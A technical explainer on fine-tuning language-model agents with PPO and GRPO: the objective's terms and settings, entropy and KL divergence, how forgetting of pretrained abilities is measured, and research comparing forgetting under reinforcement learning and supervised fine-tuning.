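# Fine-tuning language-model agents with PPO: learning rates, clipping, entropy bonuses and the loss of pretrained abilities

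## PPO fine-tuning of a language-model agent, and what forgetting means

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a model by trial and error, making actions more probable if they led to high reward and less probable if they led to low reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Their robot controllers were small networks that started from a random policy, so they had no earlier abilities to lose. A pretrained language model can already translate, write code and answer questions about history before reinforcement learning starts. An update that improves it on a new task also changes weights that those abilities depend on, so it can cause forgetting, which is the loss of those abilities.

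A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given a text. An agent is a language model whose output counts as an action, such as a command in a game, a click on a web page or a call to another program. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. In PPO fine-tuning, the policy is the model being trained, and the starting model, $\pi_0$, is that model before reinforcement learning.

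In an invented text game, the screen reads: "You are in a hall. There is a key on the floor and a locked door to the north." The agent must answer with one of six commands: *take key*, *unlock door*, *go north*, *go south*, *look* or *wait*. It earns a reward of 1 for getting through the door and 0 otherwise.

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) built a real agent much like this one in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They used Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter language model, in a grid world with six commands such as *turn left* and *pick up*. The prompt contained the goal, a description of what the agent could see, and the list of commands. For each command, they added up the model's log-probabilities for its tokens, then passed the six totals through a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one.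 This method requires a pass through the network for every command at every move, but it never produces an invalid command.

When PPO trains a chat model, the action is usually a single token. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the situation is the dialogue so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the dialogue with that token added. The algorithm is the same in both cases.

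### One cycle of PPO

A cycle begins with rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task. The policy plays, say, a hundred games and samples each command from its current probabilities, so it sometimes tries unlikely commands. The training program stores each situation, the command chosen, and the probability the policy gave that command at the time.

Next, the rollout is scored. In the text game, the environment supplies the score, so a rollout of *take key*, *unlock door*, *go north* earns 0, 0 and 1. For chat models, a separate reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of answers, scores the finished text. Many set-ups also subtract a KL penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model.

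A single reward at the end says little about which moves deserved it. PPO therefore trains a second predictor, the value model or critic, which reads a situation and estimates the reward still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.3 in the hall, 0.5 once the agent holds the key and 0.8 once the door is unlocked. The one-step surprise at move $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $V(s_t)$ the value model's prediction in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ the three moves have surprises of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The advantage of a move, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, combines its own surprise with the later ones:

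$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$, each move's advantage is just its own surprise, which varies little from game to game but is wrong wherever the value model is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the reward that actually followed minus the prediction, here 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. This avoids the value model's bias but varies with the luck of each game. A common compromise of 0.95 gives about 0.67, 0.49 and 0.20. In a losing game, the agent might begin with *go south*, after which the value model predicts only 0.1, and fall through a trapdoor on the next move. Those two moves get advantages of about −0.30 and −0.10.

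The program then updates the weights. It splits the batch into smaller pieces, computes for each piece the direction in weight space that would raise the objective, and takes a small step in that direction. Zheng and colleagues, for example, sampled 128 responses at a time and updated on 32 at a time. The program goes through the same batch several times because rollouts are slow to produce and reusing them saves a good deal of computing. However, Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient objective often made the policy change destructively fast, and they introduced clipping to limit this. If *take key* had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it and the updates have raised that to 0.36, the probability ratio is 1.2. With a typical clip range, further updates then get no incentive from this sample to raise the probability.

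After a few passes, the program discards the batch because the policy has changed since it played those games. The updated policy then plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

Clipping compares the policy with the version that produced the current batch, and that version is replaced at every cycle. This matters for forgetting because the basic algorithm never compares the policy with $\pi_0$. Small steps limit how fast the policy moves away from $\pi_0$, but limiting the total distance requires another mechanism. For example, a command with a probability of 0.01 could reach 0.38 in twenty cycles if its probability rose by a factor of 1.2 in each.

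### The objective, and where the settings enter

Schulman and colleagues combine three terms into one quantity for training to maximize:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big) \;-\; c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\mathrm{targ}}\big)^2 \;+\; c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big]$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $\theta$: the weights of the network; $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$: the average over all moves in the batch.
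- $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)$: the probability ratio, where $a_t$ is the action and $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ the weights that produced the batch. (The original paper writes $r_t$ for this, which is easy to confuse with the reward.)
- $\hat A_t$: the advantage; $\epsilon$: the clip range, so that $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2.
- $V_\theta(s_t)$: the value model's prediction; $V_t^{\mathrm{targ}}$: the target for that prediction, computed from the rewards that followed.
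- $S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$: the entropy of the policy in situation $s_t$.
- $c_1$ and $c_2$: the weights of the value loss and of the entropy bonus.

The policy term makes good actions more probable, the value loss improves the predictions used to compute the advantages, and the entropy bonus favors policies that spread probability more evenly across actions. The bonus is optional, and Schulman and colleagues left it out when they compared objectives on simulated robots.

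The clip range $\epsilon$ and the entropy coefficient $c_2$ are part of the objective, so they affect what training optimizes. The learning rate $\alpha$ belongs to the update rule instead, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$, where it scales the gradient of every term in the objective. Zheng and colleagues set it to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the value model. They had used 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, nineteen times the policy's rate, for the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers.

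The coefficient $c_1$ matters when the policy and the value model share weights. Carta and colleagues attached their value predictor to the language model and backpropagated its errors through the whole network, so in such a design the value loss also alters pretrained weights. Zheng and colleagues used a separate network for the value model, so the value loss doesn't alter the policy's weights, but this takes more memory. Their set-up holds four models at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model, and a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL penalty.

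### Entropy and KL divergence

Suppose that at some point in the game the next token is *take*, *unlock* or *go*, and that the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

$$S[p] = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The starting model's entropy is 1.04 (using natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. If training moves the probabilities to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, entropy falls to 0.36. At zero entropy, the policy always chooses the same token, so it never tries a better command or receives the reward for it.

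KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model depends on their order. For the trained policy $\pi$ above, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is 0.40 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is 0.77. The gap widens when training pushes a token's probability close to zero. If the trained probabilities are instead 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ rises only to 0.44, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ rises to 1.89. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ averages over the trained policy's outputs, so a token that policy almost never produces contributes little. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ averages over the starting model's outputs, where the same token is more common and contributes much more.

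Published KL figures use both directions. Common KL penalties use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied drift as a predictor of forgetting and used $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, computed on prompts from the new task. The 2017 PPO paper also discusses a KL penalty, but between the policy before and after a single cycle. The same KL value in two papers may therefore describe quite different amounts of change.

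A healthy entropy curve is also no evidence that a policy has stayed near its starting point, because entropy doesn't measure change from the starting model as KL divergence does. If training swapped the first two probabilities, taking the distribution from 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, entropy would stay at 1.04 while the KL divergence from the starting model rose from zero to 0.17.

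### GRPO, the close relative

Much of the recent evidence comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO keeps the probability ratio and the clipping but drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four games from the same hall earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the winning game gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each losing game gets −0.58. In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so *take key* and a pointless *wait* in the same winning game get equal credit. If all four games win or all four lose, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards.

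GRPO and PPO otherwise differ in their defaults. GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas PPO for language models usually puts it in the reward. GRPO also tends to use far more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, because the comparison within the group is its only source of advantages. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a single update per batch. With a single update, the ratio is exactly 1 when the program computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. Some parts of a GRPO result may therefore apply to PPO and others may not, depending on how many updates each run made per batch.

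### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure is simple. Choose a set of tasks outside the training target, test the starting model and the trained policy on each, and average the falls:

$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(a_j(\pi_0) - a_j(\pi)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of tasks and $a_j$ is the accuracy on task $j$. Shenfeld and colleagues used six public benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), IFEval (following explicit formatting instructions) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Suppose the text-game agent drops from 62 to 61 on a knowledge test and from 55 to 49 on a coding test, and stays at 70 on instruction following. Its forgetting is the average of the three drops, $(1 + 6 + 0)/3 \approx 2.3$ points.

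That number means little without the gain on the new task, because a run with a learning rate of zero forgets nothing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers trained with reinforcement learning, showed almost no forgetting but also negligible gains on the mathematics it had trained for. Harmon and colleagues suspect that it had hardly changed. Losing 2.3 points while the win rate in the game climbs from 30% to 85% is a much better result than losing 1 point while it climbs from 30% to 32%.

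Shenfeld and colleagues deal with this by training dozens of models with different settings and plotting each one's performance on the new task against its performance on earlier tasks. The outer edge of these points, the Pareto frontier, connects the runs that no other run beat on the new task without forgetting more. Comparing two methods' frontiers shows how much each method forgets at the same level of success on the new task. Few ablations of PPO's settings do this. When a paper compares two learning rates after the same number of training steps, one run has usually learned more than the other.

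Measured forgetting also depends on which checkpoint is used as the baseline. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, first with SFT and then with PPO, on a card game in which four cards must combine to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a separate test. During SFT, accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then declined, even as accuracy under the trained rule kept rising. PPO recovered part of the loss, but only when it started from SFT checkpoints in the middle of the range, and it rarely beat the early peak. PPO therefore improved accuracy under the changed rule relative to the end of SFT, but usually not relative to the best SFT checkpoint. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons is misleading.

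### What an average can hide

The same paper shows how an average across tasks can hide a large loss on one of them. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on reasoning examples and then with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Between the best SFT checkpoint and the end of reinforcement learning, the average over six benchmarks outside the target fell only from 55.3 to 54.6. But the IFEval score fell from 61.4 to 52.3, while MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) scores each rose by more than four points. Almost all of the IFEval loss occurred during the SFT stage, and reinforcement learning did not reverse it.

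An average over benchmarks can also miss a loss on a task it doesn't include. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) assembled *CapTrack*, a suite of 28 benchmarks. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its multilingual robustness dropped by 16.4%, even though it gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval. Those two gains alone would usually be taken to mean that the model had forgotten nothing. They trained with SFT and direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without sampling rollouts, so the size of the loss can't be used to estimate forgetting under PPO. But with any training method, a narrow choice of benchmarks can hide a loss.

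Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting question by question. They argue that facts are not interchangeable, so learning the name of one president does not make up for forgetting another. They test a model on the same questions before and after training, and count answers that go from right to wrong (1→0) as forgetting and answers that go from wrong to right (0→1) as backward transfer. Suppose the game-playing agent answered 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly before PPO and 69 after. The one-point drop could mean that it lost one correct answer and gained none, or that it lost 12 and gained 11. When Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with its code-specialized version, both at 7 billion parameters, the change in average score showed little forgetting, but the question-by-question count showed a moderate amount.

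Guessing inflates these counts, since a lucky answer before training can turn into an unlucky one afterwards with no change in knowledge. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such flips from the accuracies before and after training and the number of options $k$, and subtract it:

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\mathrm{post}})$$

The fraction is the expected share of lucky guesses, because a random guesser gets one answer right for every $k-1$ wrong. In the example it is 10%. Multiplying it by the later error rate of 31% gives 3.1%, and subtracting that lowers forgetting from 12% to 8.9%. The same deduction applies to backward transfer.

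This correction is probably too small, because it treats a question that the model guessed correctly before training as no harder than the average question afterwards, although the model will often have to guess again. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions, guesses at the other 40, and is tested twice without training in between. Ten guesses are right in the first test, and on average 7.5 of those ten are wrong in the second. The formula deducts only 3, which leaves an apparent loss of 4.5% in an unchanged model. Real models repeat many of their answers from run to run, so the true error should be smaller. Testing the starting model twice and counting the answers that flip would measure the noise directly.

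With that caveat, the survey is the broadest of its kind, with nearly 30 pairs of models and 12 public benchmarks. Training base models to reason, by SFT or reinforcement learning, produced large gains in mathematics and logic and little forgetting overall. Forgetting was moderate in general knowledge and large in "culture", a category with only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. Harmon and colleagues did not separate SFT from reinforcement learning in these results, so they cannot determine which causes more forgetting.

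The flips counted as forgetting in a before-and-after test also depend partly on when training stopped. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tracked individual problems across training checkpoints and found that answers switched between correct and incorrect. Many correct solutions appeared midway through training but were missing from the final model. Drawing answers from several checkpoints instead of only the last one raised by 4 to 19 percentage points the chance that at least one of a set of attempts was right.

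### Erased and suppressed abilities

Suppose that after PPO someone asks the game agent to translate a sentence into French, and it replies *unlock door*. Its weights may no longer support translation, or they may support it as well as before, but the agent has learned to answer with game commands instead. In both cases the user gets no translation and a benchmark score would be zero, but the second kind of loss is much easier to repair.

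The easiest way to check whether a model has lost an ability is to change the prompt. Harmon and colleagues found that code-specialized models, when asked a general question in chat format, often put the answer inside a block of program code, where the grading script could not find it. Measured forgetting therefore looked large, but it shrank a great deal when the prompt included a few worked examples. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which its developers trained with GRPO, had one of the worst results in the survey, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and produced stretches of random multilingual text. Harmon and colleagues say their measure may record a failure to draw knowledge out of a model rather than a loss of that knowledge. Thede and colleagues make a related distinction in their suite, which scores what a model can do under ideal prompting separately from what it does by default.

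Brief retraining is a stronger test, provided the retraining data do not contain the answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on the invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took the model from step 150 and from the end of the new training, retrained each version for one pass on questions about half of the old facts, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the first version and 96% for the second. Since the retraining data did not include the tested facts, they must have survived in the weights. The new training had destroyed the link between a type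 of question and the stored answer.

Two other papers found similar recoveries. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that abilities that seemed lost after fine-tuning returned quickly with a little training on the original pretraining data. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models that had lost mathematical ability regained it after brief training on chat responses unrelated to mathematics.

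Fine-tuning can erase some knowledge as well as hide it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an openly published language model, on new facts and tracked facts it had known before. When the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hides them but leaves them distinct from one another. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the hidden facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The slow decline comes from small changes particular to each fact, which accumulate, and the edit did not reverse it. When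 the new facts concerned real products, recall never recovered by itself, though the edit still restored most of the old facts.

So one training run can both suppress and erase pretrained abilities, and a short run probably suppresses more than it erases. The balance is less clear under PPO, because most of these recovery tests followed supervised training. In the closest PPO result, from Jin and colleagues, PPO repaired damage that SFT had caused.

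## Training on the model's own outputs and how far it limits forgetting

A language model usually loses much less of its earlier ability through reinforcement learning than through supervised fine-tuning on the same task. In several experiments it lost almost none, even without a KL penalty. This matters when judging low learning rates, clipping and other methods of limiting forgetting, because they can only prevent losses that would have happened without them.

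The most obvious difference between SFT and reinforcement learning is the source of the training text. SFT usually trains the policy on text from a person or another model, whose wording and style may be quite unlike the policy's own. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own outputs, so it learns only from answers it already had some chance of giving. Two research groups attribute most of the difference in forgetting to this on-policy training, while a third attributes it to the way reinforcement learning scales its updates.

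### How much ordinary reinforcement learning loses

The fairest comparison is by Shenfeld and colleagues, who tested reinforcement learning and SFT at equal accuracy on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use (writing correct calls to other programs). For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. For SFT they used the same prompts, with example answers written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They kept only correct answers for the SFT training set.

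As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the six general benchmarks stayed almost level with GRPO but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses on the benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their earlier ability at first, then lost it quickly as they approached high accuracy. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry task.

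A difference in learning rates doesn't explain this gap. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO, so the ranges overlap. Even the lowest of these rates is ten times the one used in *DeepSeekMath*.

Shenfeld and colleagues report their language-model results as curves, without a table of losses. The best source for numbers is *Retaining by Doing*, by Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one of three target tasks: IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a specified result. They measured the average drop across the other two tasks, plus a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. Their SFT examples were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each answer by its raw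 reward and doesn't estimate advantages. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

| Starting model and target | SFT: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 |
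| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 6.4 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 | 11.9 / −0.1 |

GRPO lost at most 0.2 points in five of the six cases, while SFT lost between 5.6 and 38.5. In three cases GRPO also gained more on the target than SFT did, so its smaller losses can't simply reflect less learning. The GRPO runs in the table had a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference in most cases.

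Chen and colleagues also tested conversation using AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate was 41.6% before training, zero after SFT on Countdown, and 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles. Since SFT made two passes through a set of arithmetic puzzles, it seems more likely to have suppressed the model's conversational ability than erased it. The model may have been answering ordinary questions as if they were puzzles, although only a recovery test could confirm that.

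Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a similar gap in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images. They trained the model on seven image-question tasks in sequence. Its score on MMMU (college-level questions with images) fell from 52.1 to 40.1 with SFT but rose to 54.2 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, it fell from 47.5 to 30.6 with SFT but rose to 48.3 with GRPO. This comparison is weaker evidence because the learning rate was ten times higher for SFT (10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶), which could account for some of the gap.

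Their GRPO results may not generalize to other reinforcement-learning algorithms. One of the other two they tried, at the same learning rate, left the MMLU-Pro score 12.1 points lower when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The same model scored one point higher than the starting model when asked to answer directly, so it had probably kept the knowledge but lost some of its ability to reason step by step.

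Other results for models that read images are mixed. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports that models trained with SFT learned jigsaw puzzles quickly but forgot a lot, while those trained with reinforcement learning learned slowly but kept their earlier knowledge. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that models trained with standard reinforcement learning still forgot severely across a more varied sequence of reasoning tasks.

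### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting increases with the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ between the starting model and the trained policy, measured on prompts from the new task, whichever algorithm did the training. If this holds, anyone who still has the starting model can gauge forgetting during training by computing this divergence, without the impossible task of testing the model on everything it knew before.

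Testing the rule takes hundreds of training runs, so the experiments use a small version of the problem called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and must output one of ten digit labels, but any label with the same parity as the digit counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network can answer "4", "0" or a random mixture of even labels and be right every time. Many different answers can also earn full reward in language tasks.

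They first trained a small network on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on FashionMNIST. In the SFT runs, the labels followed an arbitrary convention, such as "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd one. In the reinforcement-learning runs, any label of the correct parity earned the reward. Each method produced about 500 models, counting checkpoints saved during training.

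The SFT and reinforcement-learning models fell on a single curve when plotted by KL divergence and forgetting. A quadratic curve had an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues then fitted curves to other measures of change:

| Measure of change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ | 0.96 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ | 0.93 |
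| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, counting most the weights the earlier task relies on | 0.58 |
| Largest stretch in any direction of weight space (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Measures based on the weights predicted forgetting poorly, which matters for any method that tries to prevent forgetting by keeping weight changes small. Some runs changed the weights a lot without causing forgetting, while others caused forgetting with small changes. The number of changed weights was also a poor predictor, because it depended on the number format used in training.

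In the language-model runs, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy. That is plausible, but factors other than KL divergence could also contribute.

Longer or more aggressive training could increase both KL divergence and forgetting, so a good fit between them doesn't show that KL divergence causes forgetting. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed the SFT labels. For each digit, training labels were drawn from the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting network's own output. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. In another run, a network trained by SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched its teacher on both tasks. So SFT doesn't have to cause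 more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its examples are close enough to what the model would have produced.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in language models. They saved the answers that GRPO runs produced during training and used them for SFT. The resulting models improved slightly less on the target task than the GRPO-trained models and forgot only slightly more.

It is still unclear why a change in behavior on new-task prompts should damage performance on unrelated tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism, but they offer two clues. In the small network, the training steps that changed the outputs most on the new task also tended to move the weights in the direction that increased errors on clothing. In the language models, they compared which Wikipedia paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model,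 the GRPO model scored 0.94 and an SFT model of similar accuracy scored 0.56.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

A task usually has many solutions, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favors those near the starting model. To see why, suppose the starting model gives four possible answers to a question, and the second and fourth are correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Starting model | Own correct answers, reweighted | Imitating the fourth answer |
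|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.30 | 0.857 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0.05 | 0.143 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ | | 0 | 1.05 | 3.00 |

The simplest way to train a model on its own answers is to sample many, discard the wrong ones, and train it to imitate the rest. The correct answers, the second and fourth, start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. Filtering preserves their six-to-one ratio, so their new probabilities are 0.30/0.35 and 0.05/0.35. The KL divergence from the starting model is $-\log 0.35$, or 1.05 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), which is the lowest possible for a policy that always answers correctly. SFT on data from an expert who always gives the fourth answer produces an equally accurate policy, but with a KL divergence of $-\log 0.05$, or 3.00 nats. If the expert always gave the second answer,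 the divergence would be 1.20 nats, so how far SFT moves the model depends on whose answers it copies.

Their theorem extends this to repeated training. Let $P^*$ be the set of policies that always earn the reward, and $\Pi$ the set of policies the model can represent. Under the theorem's conditions, policy-gradient training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

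the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always succeed.

The theorem applies only when the set of answers is finite, the reward is 0 or 1, and the policies in $\Pi$ form an exponential family, which means that their log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not meet this last condition. The theorem also requires a policy in $\Pi$ that always succeeds, but every policy in an exponential family gives wrong answers some probability. These two requirements can both hold only in the limit, as the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero.

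The argument also requires the policy to fit the reweighted answers almost exactly after each reweighting, before it samples again. Ordinary gradient steps are much smaller and lead to a slightly different final policy. In a softmax policy with one adjustable score per answer, the policy gradient for answer $i$ is $p_i(r_i - J)$, where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $J$ the overall chance of success. At the start, this gradient is 0.195 for the second answer and 0.0325 for the fourth. The more common correct answer therefore gains faster, and in the limit the policy gives only that answer and loses the other correct one. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is then 1.20 nats instead of 1.05, which is still far below 3.00, so the broad argument holds.

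The theorem minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, but the rule it is meant to explain uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which was the best predictor of forgetting. In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is infinite for both trained policies, because each gives zero probability to an answer that the starting model gave half the time. If each policy instead keeps 2% of its probability for the answers that training discouraged, divided in their original proportions, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is 1.9 for the reweighted policy and 3.5 for the imitator. The reweighted policy is therefore closer to the starting model in both directions of KL.

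The two KL divergences can still rank individual runs differently. If further training reduces the reweighted policy's errors from 2% to 0.02%, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ rises only from 0.94 to 1.05, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ rises from 1.9 to 4.9. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ is then higher than the imitator's because the policy makes fewer mistakes. Comparisons of KL divergence, like comparisons of forgetting, therefore need to be between policies with equal accuracy on the new task.

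### Testing the possible causes

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways besides using the policy's own answers. It makes wrong answers less probable, scales each update by an advantage, and often includes a KL penalty. Any of these might protect earlier abilities.

To test whether forgetting depends on who writes the answers or on learning from incorrect ones, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with four objectives. These were GRPO, SFT, a version of REINFORCE that trains only on the policy's own correct answers, and SimPO, which trains on both correct and incorrect answers written by other models. The REINFORCE version preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from incorrect answers was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to limit forgetting, which depended instead on whether the policy wrote the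 answers.

Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found about the same balance of gain and loss for every model and target except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE also forgot little (see the table above), which suggests that advantages are not essential for limiting forgetting, but in several cases they learned much less than models trained with GRPO. When Llama was trained on IFEval, the two methods produced almost the same gain, but the loss was 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, so advantage estimates may well help in some settings.

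Lai and colleagues put more weight on how reinforcement learning scales its updates. They define the forgetting risk $\mathcal R(g)$ of an update $g$ as its squared size, counting most heavily the weights that earlier tasks are sensitive to. Under some technical assumptions they derive

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal R(g_{\mathrm{RL}})\big] \approx \mathrm{Var}[r]\;\mathcal R(g_{\mathrm{SFT}}),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}[r]$ is the variance of the reward over the policy's answers to a prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1 it is at most 0.25, reached when the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90% it is 0.09. By this argument, a reinforcement-learning update carries at most a quarter of the risk of an SFT update.

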